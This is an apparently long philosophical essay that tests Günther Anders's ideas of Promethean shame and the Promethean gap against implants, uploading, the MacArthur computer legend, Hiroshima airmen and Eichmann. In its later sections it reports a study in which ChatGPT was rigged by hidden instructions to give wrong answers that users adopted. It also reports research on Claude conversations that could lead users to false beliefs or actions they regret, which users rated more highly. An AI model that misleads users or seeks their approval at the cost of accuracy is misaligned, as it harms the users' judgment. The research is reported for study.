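Elon Musk has defended the brain implants of his company Neuralink in terms the instructor would have recognised. In a 2019 presentation, he said that people would be left behind even if AI turned out to be benign, and that a fast connection to the brain would let them go along for the ride. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that for an AI communicating at terabits per second, exchanging words with a person at a few bits per second would be like talking to a tree. Musk treats the AI's speed as the standard that people have to meet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging with machines was probably the best case for humanity. Merge Labs, a brain-interface company he co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with OpenAI among its investors.

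An implant may not deliver what Musk hopes for. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared estimates of how fast people process information when they type, solve puzzles or play video games, and found a rate of about ten bits per second. The senses take in roughly a hundred million times as much. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second even through electrodes, and that he could just as well use a telephone. If they are right, the bottleneck is thinking rather than the connection, and anyone who wanted to match the machine would have to change the brain itself, which would be much closer to the melting down that Anders imagined.

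Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, reject the diagnosis of shame. They argue that nobody chose the body they were born with, so a person who keeps it is no freer than one who changes it. The philosopher Max More called the right to change it "morphological freedom". An early version of the reply came from the field Anders had been writing about. In 1960 Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the word "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space*, which began as a paper for a symposium sponsored by the Air Force School of Aviation Medicine. They wrote that space travel invites man to take an active part in his own biological evolution. An astronaut who has to keep checking and adjusting things to stay alive, they argued, "becomes a slave to the machine". Devices that did this work automatically, such as a capsule that slowly injects drugs, would leave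 him "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

Anders does not think the body is sacred. His narrower objection is that people change themselves for the sake of their devices and take those devices as the model, which he finds unheard of. In doing so, they stop being their own measure and give up some or all of their freedom. He calls this attitude "hybrid humility" because it takes great arrogance to remake the human being and great humility to do it in the service of a machine.

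So the same operation can be free or unfree, depending on the reason for it. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed below the shoulders in a swimming accident, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024 and used it to play chess and browse the web. He wanted to do these things for his own reasons, and the software had to learn to read his signals. A healthy office worker who gets an implant because an AI has made her feel slow would be closer to the flight instructor.

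The office worker need not be ashamed, though. Someone who learns English to keep her job is not necessarily ashamed of her mother tongue, and she too may be responding sensibly to competition she would rather not face. Both Anders and the transhumanists tend to overlook this possibility. Pressure can limit her freedom even if she feels no shame, especially once her colleagues have the implant and her employer expects it. Transhumanists are right that changing oneself can express freedom, but her choice does so only if she can refuse the implant and still earn a living.

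Implants also become obsolete, like other products. More than 350 people received artificial retinas from Second Sight before the company dropped the product, and in 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum found patients whose devices nobody would repair or upgrade. Anders had written that human engineers would have to change the body again and again, and differently for each device. Keeping up with such changes is harder with an implant than with a phone, because each one requires surgery.

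### "Can they preserve us?"

Anders witnessed the second case himself. About ten years before the book, he visited a dying man in a Californian hospital. When Anders asked how he was, the man made a gesture that seemed to take in all humanity and murmured that none of us amounted to much. Anders asked what he meant. "Well, can they preserve us?" the man said, meaning the doctors. He added that they had no "spare men" either. When Anders still did not understand, the man asked whether we don't have spare things for everything. The man's last words in Anders's account are "Isn't it a shame?"

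Anders concludes that the man felt inferior in two ways, because he would not keep like preserved fruit and could not be replaced like a light bulb. The man measured his short life against tinned peaches and branded goods, while other dying people have measured theirs against God, the stars or the human race. Anders does not look down on him for it. He writes that the differences between these standards seemed to blur as he sat on the bed holding the man's hand.

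Anders tells the story to prove that he means real shame, not a metaphor, but it is very weak evidence for that. "Isn't it a shame?" is everyday English for "isn't it a pity?", and Anders, a native speaker of German, takes it to mean disgrace. "Preserve" can simply mean "keep alive", and the comparison with preserved fruit is Anders's own. The idea of spare men does come from the patient, who explained it when asked, but he could have been making a dry joke about his doctors. The story shows that a dying man could describe what he lacked as a spare part, but not that he was ashamed of lacking it.

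### How a light bulb outlives itself

Anders sees a new kind of immortality behind the patient's remark. Any single bulb burns out, often on a schedule its makers have calculated to keep sales up. He also mentions razor blades so durable that firms bought the patents to prevent anyone from making them. But when the owner screws in another bulb of the same model, the old one in a sense carries on, which Anders calls industrial reincarnation. It resembles Plato's philosophy, in which particular things are passing copies of lasting Ideas, except that the Idea is now a blueprint. Any item can return in a new copy as long as the owner can afford one and the manufacturer hasn't dropped the model.

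His example is the Nazi book burning of 1933. Texts could be lost when the library of Alexandria burned, but he writes that not a single page was lost in 1933, because each had hundreds or thousands of copies elsewhere. This is nearly right. The fires did destroy some records from Magnus Hirschfeld's Institute for Sexual Science in Berlin, but this exception supports his point, because those records had no copies.

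Human beings have no such siblings. Anders accepts that modern society has made them interchangeable to employers. Millions of people consume the same things and do the same work, and a firm can fill most posts within weeks. A substitute can take over everything I do at work, but he cannot be me. When he says "I am I" in the same words, he is talking about himself. Anders calls distress at this the malaise of uniqueness. Humanists have always praised each person as irreplaceable. The person with the malaise agrees, but experiences being irreplaceable as an undeserved handicap.

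Schmitt (2023), in *Emotionen in der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, suggests how someone might come to feel this way. A worker whose movements have adapted to the machine becomes banal and exchangeable beside it. Since he cannot escape this condition, he begins to see it as desirable and whatever in him remains unexchangeable as a flaw. This explanation is plausible for factory work, but nothing in Anders's account connects the patient with a factory.

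The malaise also seems to contain a mistake. When a new bulb replaces an old one, the room stays lit, which is what the owner cares about, but the old bulb is still finished. Its function continues without it, just as a clerk's job continues under her successor. So the bulb has no immortality that the patient lacks. We say that it lives on because nobody cares about that particular bulb. The patient envied it, but he could be said to live on in the same way only if his own loss did not matter.

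### Pictures as spare copies

Anders believed the malaise was general, and his "overwhelming" evidence was the modern craving for images, which he called iconomania. People cannot be mass-produced, but a photograph at least turns them into a reproduced product. He quotes a fictional visitor from another world who has never met a human being without several picture duplicates of himself and his family. Film stars succeed best at this. A star exists in thousands of copies and stays young in them, so Anders sees no basic difference between her and a widely sold nail polish. He thinks people adore her because she has broken into the world of mass-produced goods. In an endnote he adds the American custom of putting make-up on corpses, which turns the dead into attractive finished goods one last time.

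People have simpler reasons for taking pictures. Parents photograph a child's first steps because those steps will happen only once, and a traveller wants to show friends where she has been. The billions of photographs people now take of themselves fit Anders's theory somewhat better, but vanity and sociability explain them at least as well. He would need to show that people want copies of themselves because they mind that only one of them exists, and we cannot infer that from the number of pictures.

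He partly concedes this. He writes that a picture is only a substitute, because a product spreads through the world in real copies and a person only in likenesses. But he is unwilling to say that people truly wish to be mass products. They do not want to die, but they have no clear wish to live for millions of years. Similarly, they want to be rid of "there is only one of me" without wanting to fill the world with duplicates. Attributing the patient's wish to everyone would be at least a "philosophical exaggeration". Pictures may be the best solution after all, since they let people take part in serial existence and still remain themselves.

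### Scans and chatbots of the dead

Some people now hope for both things the patient asked for. Cryonics, which Robert Ettinger founded in the 1960s, aims at preservation by freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. As for spare men, Krüger (2019), in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with popularising the idea that a brain scan could make a human mind immortal. Krüger puts a chapter on Promethean shame before his history of such projects.

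The science is uncertain but not absurd. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, in *What Are Memories Made Of?* (2025), surveyed 312 neuroscientists, about 70 per cent of whom thought the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons. A preserved brain might retain that structure. The median respondent put the chance that someone could in principle emulate a whole brain from preserved tissue at roughly 40 per cent.

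If uploading works, Anders's remark about the substitute who says "I am I" becomes an objection to it. If a scanner could copy the patient without harming him, the copy would wake up in a computer with his memories and his name, while he still lay dying in the hospital bed. His spare man would be someone else. Moravec's answer is that a person is a pattern, not the matter that carries it, and so survives wherever the pattern runs. This treats people the way Anders treats light bulbs. It sounds most convincing when the scan destroys the original, because then no original patient is left to dispute it. Someone who accepts Moravec's answer might still welcome an upload out of love of life, without being ashamed of existing only once, just as a person can take medicine without being ashamed of having been ill.

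Chatbots modelled on the dead already exist, and they need only recordings and texts. In November 2025 the app company 2wai advertised such avatars with a film in which a woman, and later her son, talk to her dead mother over many years. The advertisement claims that three minutes of footage can last forever. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) recommends another of Anders's ideas for thinking about chatbots, "cozification", in which something that should strike people as radically alien seems familiar. The review applies the term to flattering chatbots, but a program that speaks in a dead mother's voice is a stronger example. Many viewers found the advertisement repellent, which suggests that the craving for copies has limits.

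These programs also weaken the case for the malaise of uniqueness because the people who want them are mostly bereaved. In August 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI avatar of Joaquin Oliver, who was killed at 17 in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. His parents had commissioned the avatar and wanted it to speak for gun control. His father said he knew it could not bring his son back, but that hearing his voice was a blessing. Another son could not have consoled these parents for losing Joaquin, and an avatar of a different boy would have been no use to them.

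## General MacArthur and the "electric brain": handing a decision to a machine

The exhibition visitor and the dying patient were private people, and nobody can now check what Anders wrote about them, but his next incident involves a public figure, the American general Douglas MacArthur. Anders presented it as an identifiable historical event in which a machine put a human being to shame in full view of the world. Early in the Korean War, he wrote, MacArthur proposed measures that could have started a third world war, and his superiors let a computer decide whether to take the risk. There is no good evidence that this happened, though readers still repeat the story.

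### The machine's verdict

Anders gives no source for the computer's role and treats the whole affair as common knowledge. In his account, the people who overruled MacArthur wanted the last word to be objective, so they did not want to decide the matter themselves or pass it to someone with better political or moral judgment. Anders jokes that only statements made by objects now count as objective. He says they had no particular reason to doubt MacArthur's intelligence and objected only that his brain was human.

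The operators "fed" the machine data on the American economy and the enemy's. The data had to be numerical, and the operators had decided in advance to use them to answer only whether the war would pay. Dead people and devastated countries could be counted only as profit or loss, and the question of whether the war would be just could not be included. Anders imagines that the operators would have been embarrassed to ask it, and that the machine would have reacted to such sentimental fodder with an electric twisting of the bowels. After a few seconds, the machine calculated that a wider war would be a losing business and a catastrophe for the American economy. MacArthur had to accept this, and his military career was over.

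According to Anders, people who consult a machine in this way give up their own competence to decide. They can hardly calculate compared with the machine, so they conclude that they don't count. The step is easier in German, where *rechnen* means both to calculate and to count, and a person who is *unzurechnungsfähig* is not of sound mind. They also stop seeing problems that nobody can calculate as problems at all. Anders compares this to logical empiricism, the school of philosophy that dismissed questions as meaningless if no observation could settle them.

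The machine's answer was more humane than MacArthur's plan, and Anders grants that this was great luck, perhaps for all humanity. He still calls the episode the most momentous defeat humanity has ever inflicted on itself. He argues that human beings lost their standing when they put the question to a thing and waited for its answer, and that a humane answer could not restore it. He calls the reprieve a death sentence because people had made a thing the source of mercy.

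In an endnote, Anders writes that anyone who realises he may owe his life to a device's "no" will want to sink into the ground in shame. He distinguishes this feeling from Promethean shame. The person is ashamed that Promethean shame exists, and Anders thinks this new shame may be the first corrective to the old one.

After returning to civilian life, MacArthur became head of an office-machine company. Anders suggests that he did it for revenge, because there he could at least give the machines orders, but admits that this motive may belong to "Philosophy Fiction". In another endnote, he imagines MacArthur discovering that he can't run a company without the verdicts of machines either. But Anders presents the computer's part in the war as fact, without a similar caveat.

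### What the record shows

MacArthur did want a wider war. Bone, an editor of Bertrand Russell's papers, traces his tension with President Harry Truman back to at least November 1950, when the administration rejected MacArthur's call to bomb Chinese bases in Manchuria and bring in Chinese Nationalist troops. Truman had already forbidden him to cross into Manchuria or the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman's War*. MacArthur then made the disagreement public. On 5 April 1951 the Republican congressman Joseph Martin released a letter in which MacArthur criticised Truman's strategy of limited war, and on 11 April Truman dismissed him.

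Identifiable people made that decision and gave reasons for it. According to Time magazine, the real issue was Far Eastern policy, on which MacArthur disagreed with Secretary of State Dean Acheson. In May and June, senators questioned MacArthur, Acheson and the Joint Chiefs of Staff for seven weeks. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told them that MacArthur's strategy would lead to "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time". The administration feared that the Soviet Union would enter the war or attack in Europe, and that America's allies would break away. These were judgments about other people's intentions, which no computer of 1951 could have made. The administration also had reason to doubt MacArthur himself. In October 1950 he had told Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention, and within weeks Chinese armies were driving his forces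 out of North Korea.

No verdict settled whether to widen the war. WW2DB's *5 Apr 1951* records that on the day Martin released the letter, the Joint Chiefs drafted orders authorising MacArthur to attack airfields in Manchuria and Shandong, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In January 1952, nine months after the dismissal, Truman drafted an ultimatum in his private journal threatening the Soviet Union and China with all-out war, but he never sent it.

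A computer for military planning did exist in Washington. Ghosts of DC (2026), a website on the city's history, quotes a New York Times report written on 20 June 1950, five days before the Korean War began. It describes a machine that the National Bureau of Standards had devised for the Air Force to handle military budget figures. Air Force planners wanted such machines to work out how many people, aircraft and supplies a plan would require. Somebody may have used this one to estimate what a wider war would cost, and people may later have described the estimate as a decision. That is speculation, and even if it is true, the computer only estimated costs. The public record cannot rule out that an official consulted a computer about MacArthur's plan, but Anders is the only source for the claim that a computer made the final decision.

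MacArthur's later job is well documented. Remington Rand made him chairman of its board in the summer of 1952, more than a year after his dismissal and after he had hoped in vain for the Republican presidential nomination. The company sold typewriters and electric razors, as well as the UNIVAC computer, which it had added by buying the firm of the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly in 1950. It had already hired Leslie Groves, the general who ran the atomic bomb project. Famous generals are obviously useful to a firm that sells to the government, so the appointment can be explained without revenge as a motive.

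An essay on Political Theology Network nevertheless repeats the computer story as history and says the outsourcing of decisions about war began with it. The essay mentions the "resulting damage and death", although in Anders's version the machine's answer prevented the wider war. Some of Anders's readers have accepted his story because of its source, as he accused MacArthur's superiors of doing with the machine's answer.

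### How much of the argument is left

Anders's historical claim is wrong. He used MacArthur to show that people had publicly declared themselves unfit to decide, but in 1951 they did nearly the opposite. An elected president overruled a general, and the Senate made both sides explain themselves. The case is also a poor example of shame, because no machine humiliated MacArthur.

Anders can still argue that if people let a calculation settle such a question, they lose something even when the answer is good. This could be true whether or not anyone did so in 1951. Philosophers often argue from invented cases, such as the runaway tram. An invented case can show what would be wrong with handing over a decision, but not that people are inclined to do it, which is the part of Anders's thesis that concerns obsolescence.

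Anders's claim that incalculable questions get left out fairly described the computers of his day, but it doesn't fit language models. A language model asked whether a war would be just returns several fluent paragraphs. In 1951 an official had to think about that question himself, if only because no machine could process it. An official today can get an answer in seconds. The moral question is no longer left out, but officials can now be tempted to hand it to a machine.

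Anders also blames machines for something people do without them. When people agree to treat a number as final, they stop weighing other considerations, whether a person or a machine produced the number. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara judged progress partly by counts of enemy dead, which soldiers made and officers added up. Officials who ask what a war would cost, and then argue about whether it would be right, are still making the decision themselves.

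It is harder to say whether a humane answer can be a defeat. Anders argues partly that the answer was humane by accident, since the calculation ruled out the war because it was unprofitable and would have approved a profitable one. This is convincing, but it applies equally to a human accountant and would not apply to a machine that weighed the right things. Anders's deeper complaint is that nobody decided. He writes that whoever transfers responsibility from a person to a device transfers his own along with it. An essay on Political Theology applies his phrase about machines that "now whirr and hum and assume responsibility" to AI.

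A machine can't assume responsibility, because nobody can punish it or make it resign. The officials in the story chose the computer, the data and the question, and they agreed to obey the result, so they would have been as responsible as before, though they could have denied it more easily. If officials did this regularly, they might also lose the habit of judging for themselves, which the political theorist Elke Schwarz calls moral atrophy.

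### Experiments with wrong answers

Psychologists can test how readily people hand over their judgment. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five.

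In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory worked on seven such puzzles. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could ask ChatGPT for help inside the questionnaire as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates its influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The comparison with people working alone is more telling:

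| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

The experimenters assigned people and answers at random, so we can tell that the bad advice caused the fall of 14 percentage points in the last row. Shaw and Nave call this behavior cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using it to help with one's own reasoning. It persisted in a later experiment with 450 people, where some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for, but they rejected 42 per cent of it, compared with 20 per cent in the control group.

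The same figures support a partial defence of the participants. If the assistant is wrong half the time, the two lower rows of the table average 51 per cent, which is better than the 46 per cent that people achieved alone. Even a very unreliable adviser helped a little, because people were wrong more than half the time without it. The advantage vanished among those with money and feedback, who solved 63 per cent of the puzzles with the assistant available and 64 per cent without it. Bad advice does the most harm to people who would otherwise have made the effort to think. In the participants' defence, they also had no reason to expect a rigged assistant.

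One result does not fit Anders's account. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. If they had felt as T. supposedly felt at the exhibition, they should have become less sure of themselves. Shaw and Nave measured confidence in answers, not self-respect, so the result doesn't refute Promethean shame. But it suggests that people can hand over their judgment without first feeling inferior to the machine.

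### Skill, and conversations outside the laboratory

People who defer to a machine for long enough may lose the ability to decide without it. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the system in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had grown used to the AI's prompts and paid less attention without them.

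The drop is large for so short a time, but an observational study cannot establish its cause. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled in the second period, so the doctors may have been overworked. Something besides lost skill had probably changed, because even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. That is below their earlier unaided rate, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection.

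Anders worried less about questions with correct answers, like those about puzzles and bowel growths, than about questions of what people ought to do. The best evidence on the latter comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not their own, or to actions they would not stand behind. They found severe potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for such value judgments in about one in 2,100, and for such actions in about one in 6,000.

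In some of these conversations, users asked Claude to judge a partner's character, or had it write entire messages to people close to them, which they apparently sent word for word. Some later regretted it. The rates are low, though not negligible given how many people use chatbots. The classifier also measured potential for harm rather than actual harm. Most worryingly, users rated these conversations higher than others, so a company that trains its chatbot on user approval could make the problem worse without intending to.

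### When deferring is responsible

Following a better adviser is often sensible, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal. Refusing to defer can also be a mistake. On 4 November 1952, a few months after MacArthur joined Remington Rand, CBS used a UNIVAC to forecast the presidential election. From a small share of the votes, the program predicted 438 electoral votes for Dwight Eisenhower, who went on to win 442. The polls had pointed to a close race, so the people in charge did not believe the forecast and held it back while the engineers adjusted the program to give a narrower result.

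Giving a human the last word doesn't always improve a decision either. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. The losses were concentrated where the AI was more accurate than the human, presumably because people overruled it when it was right.

If a person cannot tell good advice from bad, she does better by following an adviser who is right more often than she is. To know whether an adviser is, she needs its record on similar questions. UNIVAC had no such record for elections, which makes the caution at CBS look less foolish. The adviser must also be answering the question she has to settle. A president cannot decide whether to fight a war from a forecast of its cost alone, however accurate. Somebody has to be able to notice when the advice is wrong and carry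 on without it, so lost skill would matter even if the AI were usually better than the doctor. Whoever follows the advice must also answer for the result and cannot use the machine's advice as an excuse.

A doctor who lets a well-tested program point out a possible growth, and then examines it herself, can meet all these conditions. A government that let a program decide whether to risk a world war could meet hardly any of them. There have been too few world wars to test the program's forecasts, citizens would disagree about what to count as a loss, and nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

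Such a promise answers only part of Anders's worry, since a person can have formal control and still approve whatever the machine reports. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Years later, Petrov said he had put his chances of being right at about fifty-fifty.

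## The Hiroshima airman and Eichmann's son: making more than one can imagine

Stanislav Petrov did not have to imagine what five real missiles would have done, and on Anders's account nobody could have. This is the Promethean gap, in which people's ability to make things exceeds their ability to picture, feel and take responsibility for the effects.

In his 1956 introduction, Anders finds this gap between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between a device and the human body. Marxists had already noticed that ideas lag behind economic conditions, but he thought this was only one example of something much wider.

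### Why larger deeds meet less resistance

The essay on the atomic bomb explains how the gap works. Each human faculty has a limit beyond which it stops registering increases. People can plan and carry out the destruction of a city, but when they try to imagine the result, they get a blurred picture of smoke, blood and rubble, and they feel even less than they picture. In Anders's formula, we can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent of one at most. He did not measure these figures, and they change from page to page.

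Anders doesn't regard the gap between what people can do and what they can feel as a defect in itself. He writes that it would probably be a biological disadvantage if people could feel as much as they can do. The trouble starts when the faculties grow so far apart that they lose all connection. When duty conflicted with inclination, the same person at least felt both, but now there is no conflict. Anders's example is the extermination camp employee who was also a good father, and whose two roles did not disturb each other because they were no longer connected.

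Responsibility fails when imagination does, because fear and remorse restrain people only from what they can picture. Someone who would shrink from killing one person may help to kill a hundred thousand without hesitating. A commander-in-chief can imagine a nuclear war no better than an infantryman can. Information does not help much either. Anders suspects that people sometimes say "I know, I know" to avoid having to know any more.

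Anders called the gap "Promethean" partly to connect it with Promethean shame, and the two are easy to confuse. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, describes the gap as a confusion of creator and creation, but Anders used that phrase for the shame of T., the exhibition visitor. T. was acutely aware of the machines and wanted to be like them, whereas someone affected by the gap fails to grasp what machines do, usually without noticing, and may be proud of them.

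In both shame and the gap, human beings lag behind their products, in body or in feeling. Shame can also widen the gap, because someone who judges himself by a machine will see his slow feelings as a fault to get rid of. Anders wants the ashamed person to stop using the product as a measure, but to close the gap he wants imagination to grow until it matches what the product can do.

### The monastery and the refrigerator

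Anders illustrates the gap with two American airmen. One was a bomber pilot who had helped destroy whole cities without reflecting on it. According to newspaper reports, he tried and failed after the war to retrace what he had done, and fled distraught into a monastery. A year later the papers quoted him as saying "I still don't get it." Anders calls this the classic testimony of a man trying in vain to catch up with himself. When an interviewer asked the other airman what he had thought about during his flight, he said he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

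Neither remark proves much. The man in the monastery may have meant that he did not understand how God could allow such a war, or why he had survived it. The man with the refrigerator may have kept his mind on his debts because he was frightened. His answer shows that he did not think about the people below him, but Anders needs to show that he could not have.

### Claude Eatherly

In 1959 Anders read in Newsweek about Claude Eatherly, who seemed to be attempting the same thing as the pilot in the monastery. Eatherly, a Texan, had flown the weather plane over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and reported that conditions were good enough for the attack. After the war he tried to kill himself, forged a cheque and held up shops without taking any money. Psychiatrists at a veterans' hospital in Waco were treating him when Anders wrote to him that June. *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962)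 contains their letters and came out in the United States a year after the German edition.

In his first letter, Anders tells Eatherly that technology has made it possible to become "guiltlessly guilty", because people can serve like screws in a machine, in actions whose effects they cannot see and would not approve of if they could. Anders argues that Eatherly's attempt to repent had to fail because he had left 200,000 dead behind him, and nobody can repent 200,000 deaths. He still finds it consoling that Eatherly tried, and contrasts him with President Truman, who had said in an interview that he felt no pangs of conscience. Anders explains Eatherly's crimes as an attempt to prove his guilt by doing things that everyone recognised as wrong, since the public praised him for the deed he felt guilty about.

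In his foreword to the letters, Robert Jungk recalls a rumour that one of the Hiroshima pilots had entered a monastery. He calls it a myth, since the officer in question had become director of a chocolate factory, but he thought it "more true than reality" because somebody was bound to repent sooner or later. Anders's pilot may have been someone else, because the 1956 book does not connect him with Hiroshima. Jungk and Anders both had the idea of a repentant pilot before they found Eatherly.

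Other writers soon objected. Bryden (1962), in *The Myth of Major Eatherly*, pointed out that Anders had never met Eatherly. Anders had asked early on for permission to publish the letters. He had also drafted a telegram to Hiroshima in Eatherly's name, which Eatherly only had to approve by replying "OK". Bryden saw little difference between how the Air Force had used Eatherly and how the peace movement was using him. He also questioned the authorities, asking why a hospital had held on to a voluntary patient.

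Two journalists then investigated Eatherly's life, and Commentary's *The Eatherly Case* compares their books with the letters. William Bradford Huie (1964) thought Eatherly was a vain petty criminal, occasionally schizophrenic, who had discovered that strange crimes brought him attention without punishment. In Huie's view, only lawyers, psychiatrists and philosophers connected Eatherly's troubles with Hiroshima. Ronnie Dugger (1967), who knew Eatherly and liked him, refuted much of this. But Dugger did not portray him as a martyr, as Anders had, and attributed his work for peace to a mixture of vanity and real concern. Anders had insisted that Eatherly was sane, but both journalists believed he had been out of his mind at times, and they reported that Eatherly thought so too.

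Eatherly also embellished his own story. Time's *Books* column reports that he claimed to have taken part in the Nagasaki raid, a claim Bryden had repeated as fact while attacking the myth. He told Huie that people would remember him and Truman as "the hero and the villain". HUMAN's Dutch documentary *Kroniek van een mythe* reports that when he died in 1978, a news agency announced the death of the "Hiroshima pilot".

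Dugger's view seems the most likely, and it gives Anders's theory very little support. Jungk's foreword mentions that Eatherly had a nervous breakdown in 1943, after thirteen months of patrols over the Pacific, so he was vulnerable well before Hiroshima. His plane had left the area before the bomb fell, so if he really did see burning faces in his nightmares, he had imagined them, and more vividly than Anders's theory allows. If he made the nightmares up, they are not evidence for the theory either.

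Most of the other airmen were no more troubled than they would have been by an ordinary raid, as Commentary notes. Anders would say that they had failed to imagine what they had done. But their clear consciences don't prove that, because they may have imagined it and believed it was right because it would end the war, which is roughly how Bryden defends them. Even Truman fits Anders's account badly. According to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, Truman told his cabinet four days after Hiroshima that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. He said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he didn't like killing "all those kids".

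### The letter to Klaus Eichmann

Anders presented Eatherly as the opposite of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the extermination camps. Israeli agents captured Eichmann in 1960, and at his trial in Jerusalem he described himself as a minor functionary who had obeyed orders. Eatherly could have made the same defence with more justification, but he accepted responsibility.

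Two years after Israel hanged Eichmann, Anders, in *We sons of Eichmann*, addressed an open letter to his son Klaus. He told him that the Eichmann problem was not over, and that everyone alive was a child of Eichmann's world, because the conditions that had made the killing possible still existed. (One of them, he thought, was that the world was turning into a single machine with people as its parts.)

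The gap has two effects that let people take part in killing. Division of labour hides the result of their work, so a clerk who draws up a train timetable sees only the timetable. Even if he learns where the trains are going, the number of victims is too large for him to take in. The murder of one person would horrify him, but he cannot feel that horror at six million deaths, so it does not stop him.

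Anders did not mean this as an excuse. If a person honestly tries to picture the effects of his work and fails, he learns from the failure that he is involved in something he cannot answer for, and he can refuse to go on. In his first letter to Eatherly, Anders had already written that only this experience of failing could keep people from taking part in such a deed again. This is probably the most useful idea in either correspondence, because it works even if nobody can close the gap.

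Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, which began in 1961, support Anders's point about distance. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. About 65 per cent continued to the highest level when the man was in another room, but only 30 per cent did so when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. When the volunteer did a secondary task and somebody else gave the shocks, 37 out of 40 stayed to the end. Some volunteers later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern fits Anders's argument.

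Eichmann is a poor example of the gap. He had visited killing sites, and he testified that what he saw there sickened him. Yet in Argentina in 1957, he told the journalist Willem Sassen that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted. He seems to have known what he was doing and wanted more of it. The historian Christopher Browning studied a battalion of German reserve policemen who shot at least 38,000 Jews at close range. Before their first massacre, the commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. Hatred, obedience and loyalty to comrades can produce mass murder without any failure of imagination. Anders's explanation fits the railway officials much better than it fits Eichmann or the policemen.

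### Exercises for the imagination

Because the gap is dangerous, Anders calls trying to close it the decisive moral task of the age. He proposes "moral stretching exercises", in which people deliberately strain their imagination and feelings beyond what they are used to. He does not know whether this can be done, and if the capacity to feel is fixed, he considers the situation hopeless. But he suspects that people may believe it is fixed out of laziness, and he says the only way to find out is to try.

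In 1956 Anders thought nobody could give instructions for the exercises. He described only the moment before they begin, when a person recites to himself what he has not yet managed to imagine, as if calling across the gap to faculties that have stayed behind. A few years later he was more practical. In the "Commandments in the Atomic Age", which he sent to Eatherly in July 1959, he told readers to make "Atom" their first thought on waking and to have the courage to be afraid.

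Anders notices that he is asking for something close to the human engineering he condemned, since both force people beyond their natural limits. He answers with a pun on the German verb *einholen*, which means both to catch up with something and to haul it in. He wants people to catch up with their devices in order to regain control of them, not to fit them better. The distinction is fair, but it concerns the purpose of pushing people past their limits and does not make the attempt any more likely to succeed.

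Anders draws on history and art to argue that feelings can stretch. He says that every new religion created feelings that had not existed before, and that Nazi propaganda manufactured new feelings on a colossal scale. His longest example is listening to a symphony by Anton Bruckner. The music is so vast that it expands the listener's soul to a size it could not reach unaided, yet a human being composed it. We can therefore regard the symphony as a device people have built to enlarge their own capacity to feel.

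Many listeners will recognise the experience of music enlarging the soul, but Anders needs feelings that grow in response to victims, and the capacity for one large feeling may not transfer to another. Hitler revered Bruckner and in 1937 unveiled a bust of the composer in the Walhalla, a German hall of fame. In 1945, German radio played the slow movement of Bruckner's Seventh Symphony around the announcement of Hitler's death.

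### What psychologists have found

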